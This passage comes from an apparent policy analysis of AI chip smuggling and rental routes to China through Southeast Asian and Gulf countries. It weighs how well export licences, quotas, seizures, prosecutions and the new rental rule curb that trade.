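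The prediction has been fairly accurate. Investigators, prosecutors or journalists have since linked six of the ten countries to alleged or traced shipments of chips to China: India, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. Indonesia has a disputed police inquiry and a large rental. The other three are the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

Licensing rules, as well as busy ports, seem to help explain which countries are on the list. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had plausible demand for advanced chips, and sales to ordinary buyers there did not need an American licence. The UAE is a major re-export centre, but sales there and to Saudi Arabia already needed a licence, and few advanced chips arrived until 2026. Vietnam weakens this explanation, because C4ADS traced shipments through it even though it has been under the same requirement as the Gulf states.

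The Thai case also shows that smugglers do not need a major port. The alleged buyer ordered servers that would have used a large part of Thailand's AI data centre capacity, and Super Micro kept delivering. Demand only has to look plausible to the seller, who profits from believing in it. The claim about hubs is therefore partly right. Hubs make diversion easier to hide, but it seems to matter more whether anyone asked about the buyer before shipping.

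### Does pressure move the trade?

There is little direct evidence of chip smugglers finding new routes, though it is natural to expect them to, as traders supplying Russia did within months. The clearest example is the Chinese company whose engineers carried hard drives to Kuala Lumpur. It had rented servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that after Singapore tightened its checks, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to register a business locally, so the name on the contract changed while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

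There is better evidence that buyers switch from one channel to another. Renting chips abroad grew after the 2023 headquarters rule, and smuggling grew when Washington blocked the H20. In both cases demand stayed the same and buyers moved to the next cheapest option. The restriction on rental could also push them to another channel.

Moving the trade to another country should be harder for AI servers than it was for machine parts. A trader can ship bearings through almost any warehouse, but a company ordering thousands of servers needs a believable data centre to put them in, so an order that looks plausible in Malaysia would stand out in Laos. Large rentals of computing power are even slower to move because they need buildings and electricity. ChinaTalk calculated from Epoch AI's data that about 94 percent of the tracked overseas computing power at sites linked to Chinese tenants was in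 three data centres in Johor.

If smugglers respond to the November rule by moving to countries outside the list of five, such as India, AI chip imports there should rise faster than data centre capacity over the next year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a public database of chip imports, built from customs records, that could show whether this happens. The comparison would still miss any trade that shifted to false customs declarations.

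### What each tool can reach

Authorities have recovered almost none of the smuggled hardware. Malaysia's two seizures and the largest American one total about $75 million, part of it in cash. At $34,000 a chip, that is equivalent to about 2,200 chips, or half a percent of the roughly 450,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. In October 2023, one company's compliance staff refused a $170 million order, more than twice the value of all three seizures combined.

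| Tool | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inducements | Governments and large companies that want more chips | Small resellers with nothing to gain |
| Quotas | The total, including diversions nobody detects | Rented use, and smuggling within the quota |
| Country licences | Each declared order, before it ships | Buyers who lie, and countries not on the list |
| Host-country law | Warehouses, bank accounts and local suspects | Conduct that is lawful there, and chips held abroad |
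| American prosecution | People, records and money in the United States | Most foreign buyers, and chips already in China |

Of these tools, only quotas would work without anyone identifying a smuggler. CSIS described the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to shrink the surplus that could reach China instead of policing every point along the way. Because BIS never enforced the rule, this advantage is untested.

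Licences have the best record of stopping large, open purchases. BIS's refusal to act on the ByteDance and Alibaba applications kept 1.12 million H200s out of Chinese-owned data centres in Southeast Asia. That is more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled. But those companies applied in their own names. A smuggler would apply through a front company, and BIS could approve the application by mistake.

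The rental rule extends licensing to the use of chips, which none of the tools in the table covers reliably. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would put the computing power available to leading Chinese developers a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would put them five or six months behind. The rule's effect depends heavily on how strictly BIS applies the exception for recommender systems, since ByteDance probably accounts for most of the revenue of the company that runs the two largest Johor sites. American pressure can also work without a formal refusal. Early in November, before the rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns.

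Host-country laws and prosecutions depend on investigations, and BIS has had little money to carry them out. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. Licensing makes investigations easier because, if a buyer lies to get a licence, BIS has a named recipient and a stated address to check, and prosecutors have a false statement to build a case on.

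Inducements depend on licensing even more directly, as the UAE's bargain showed. Malaysia had little reason to bargain for chips that its companies could already buy freely. It has a reason now, but BIS has not said what Malaysia must do to get the licence requirement lifted.
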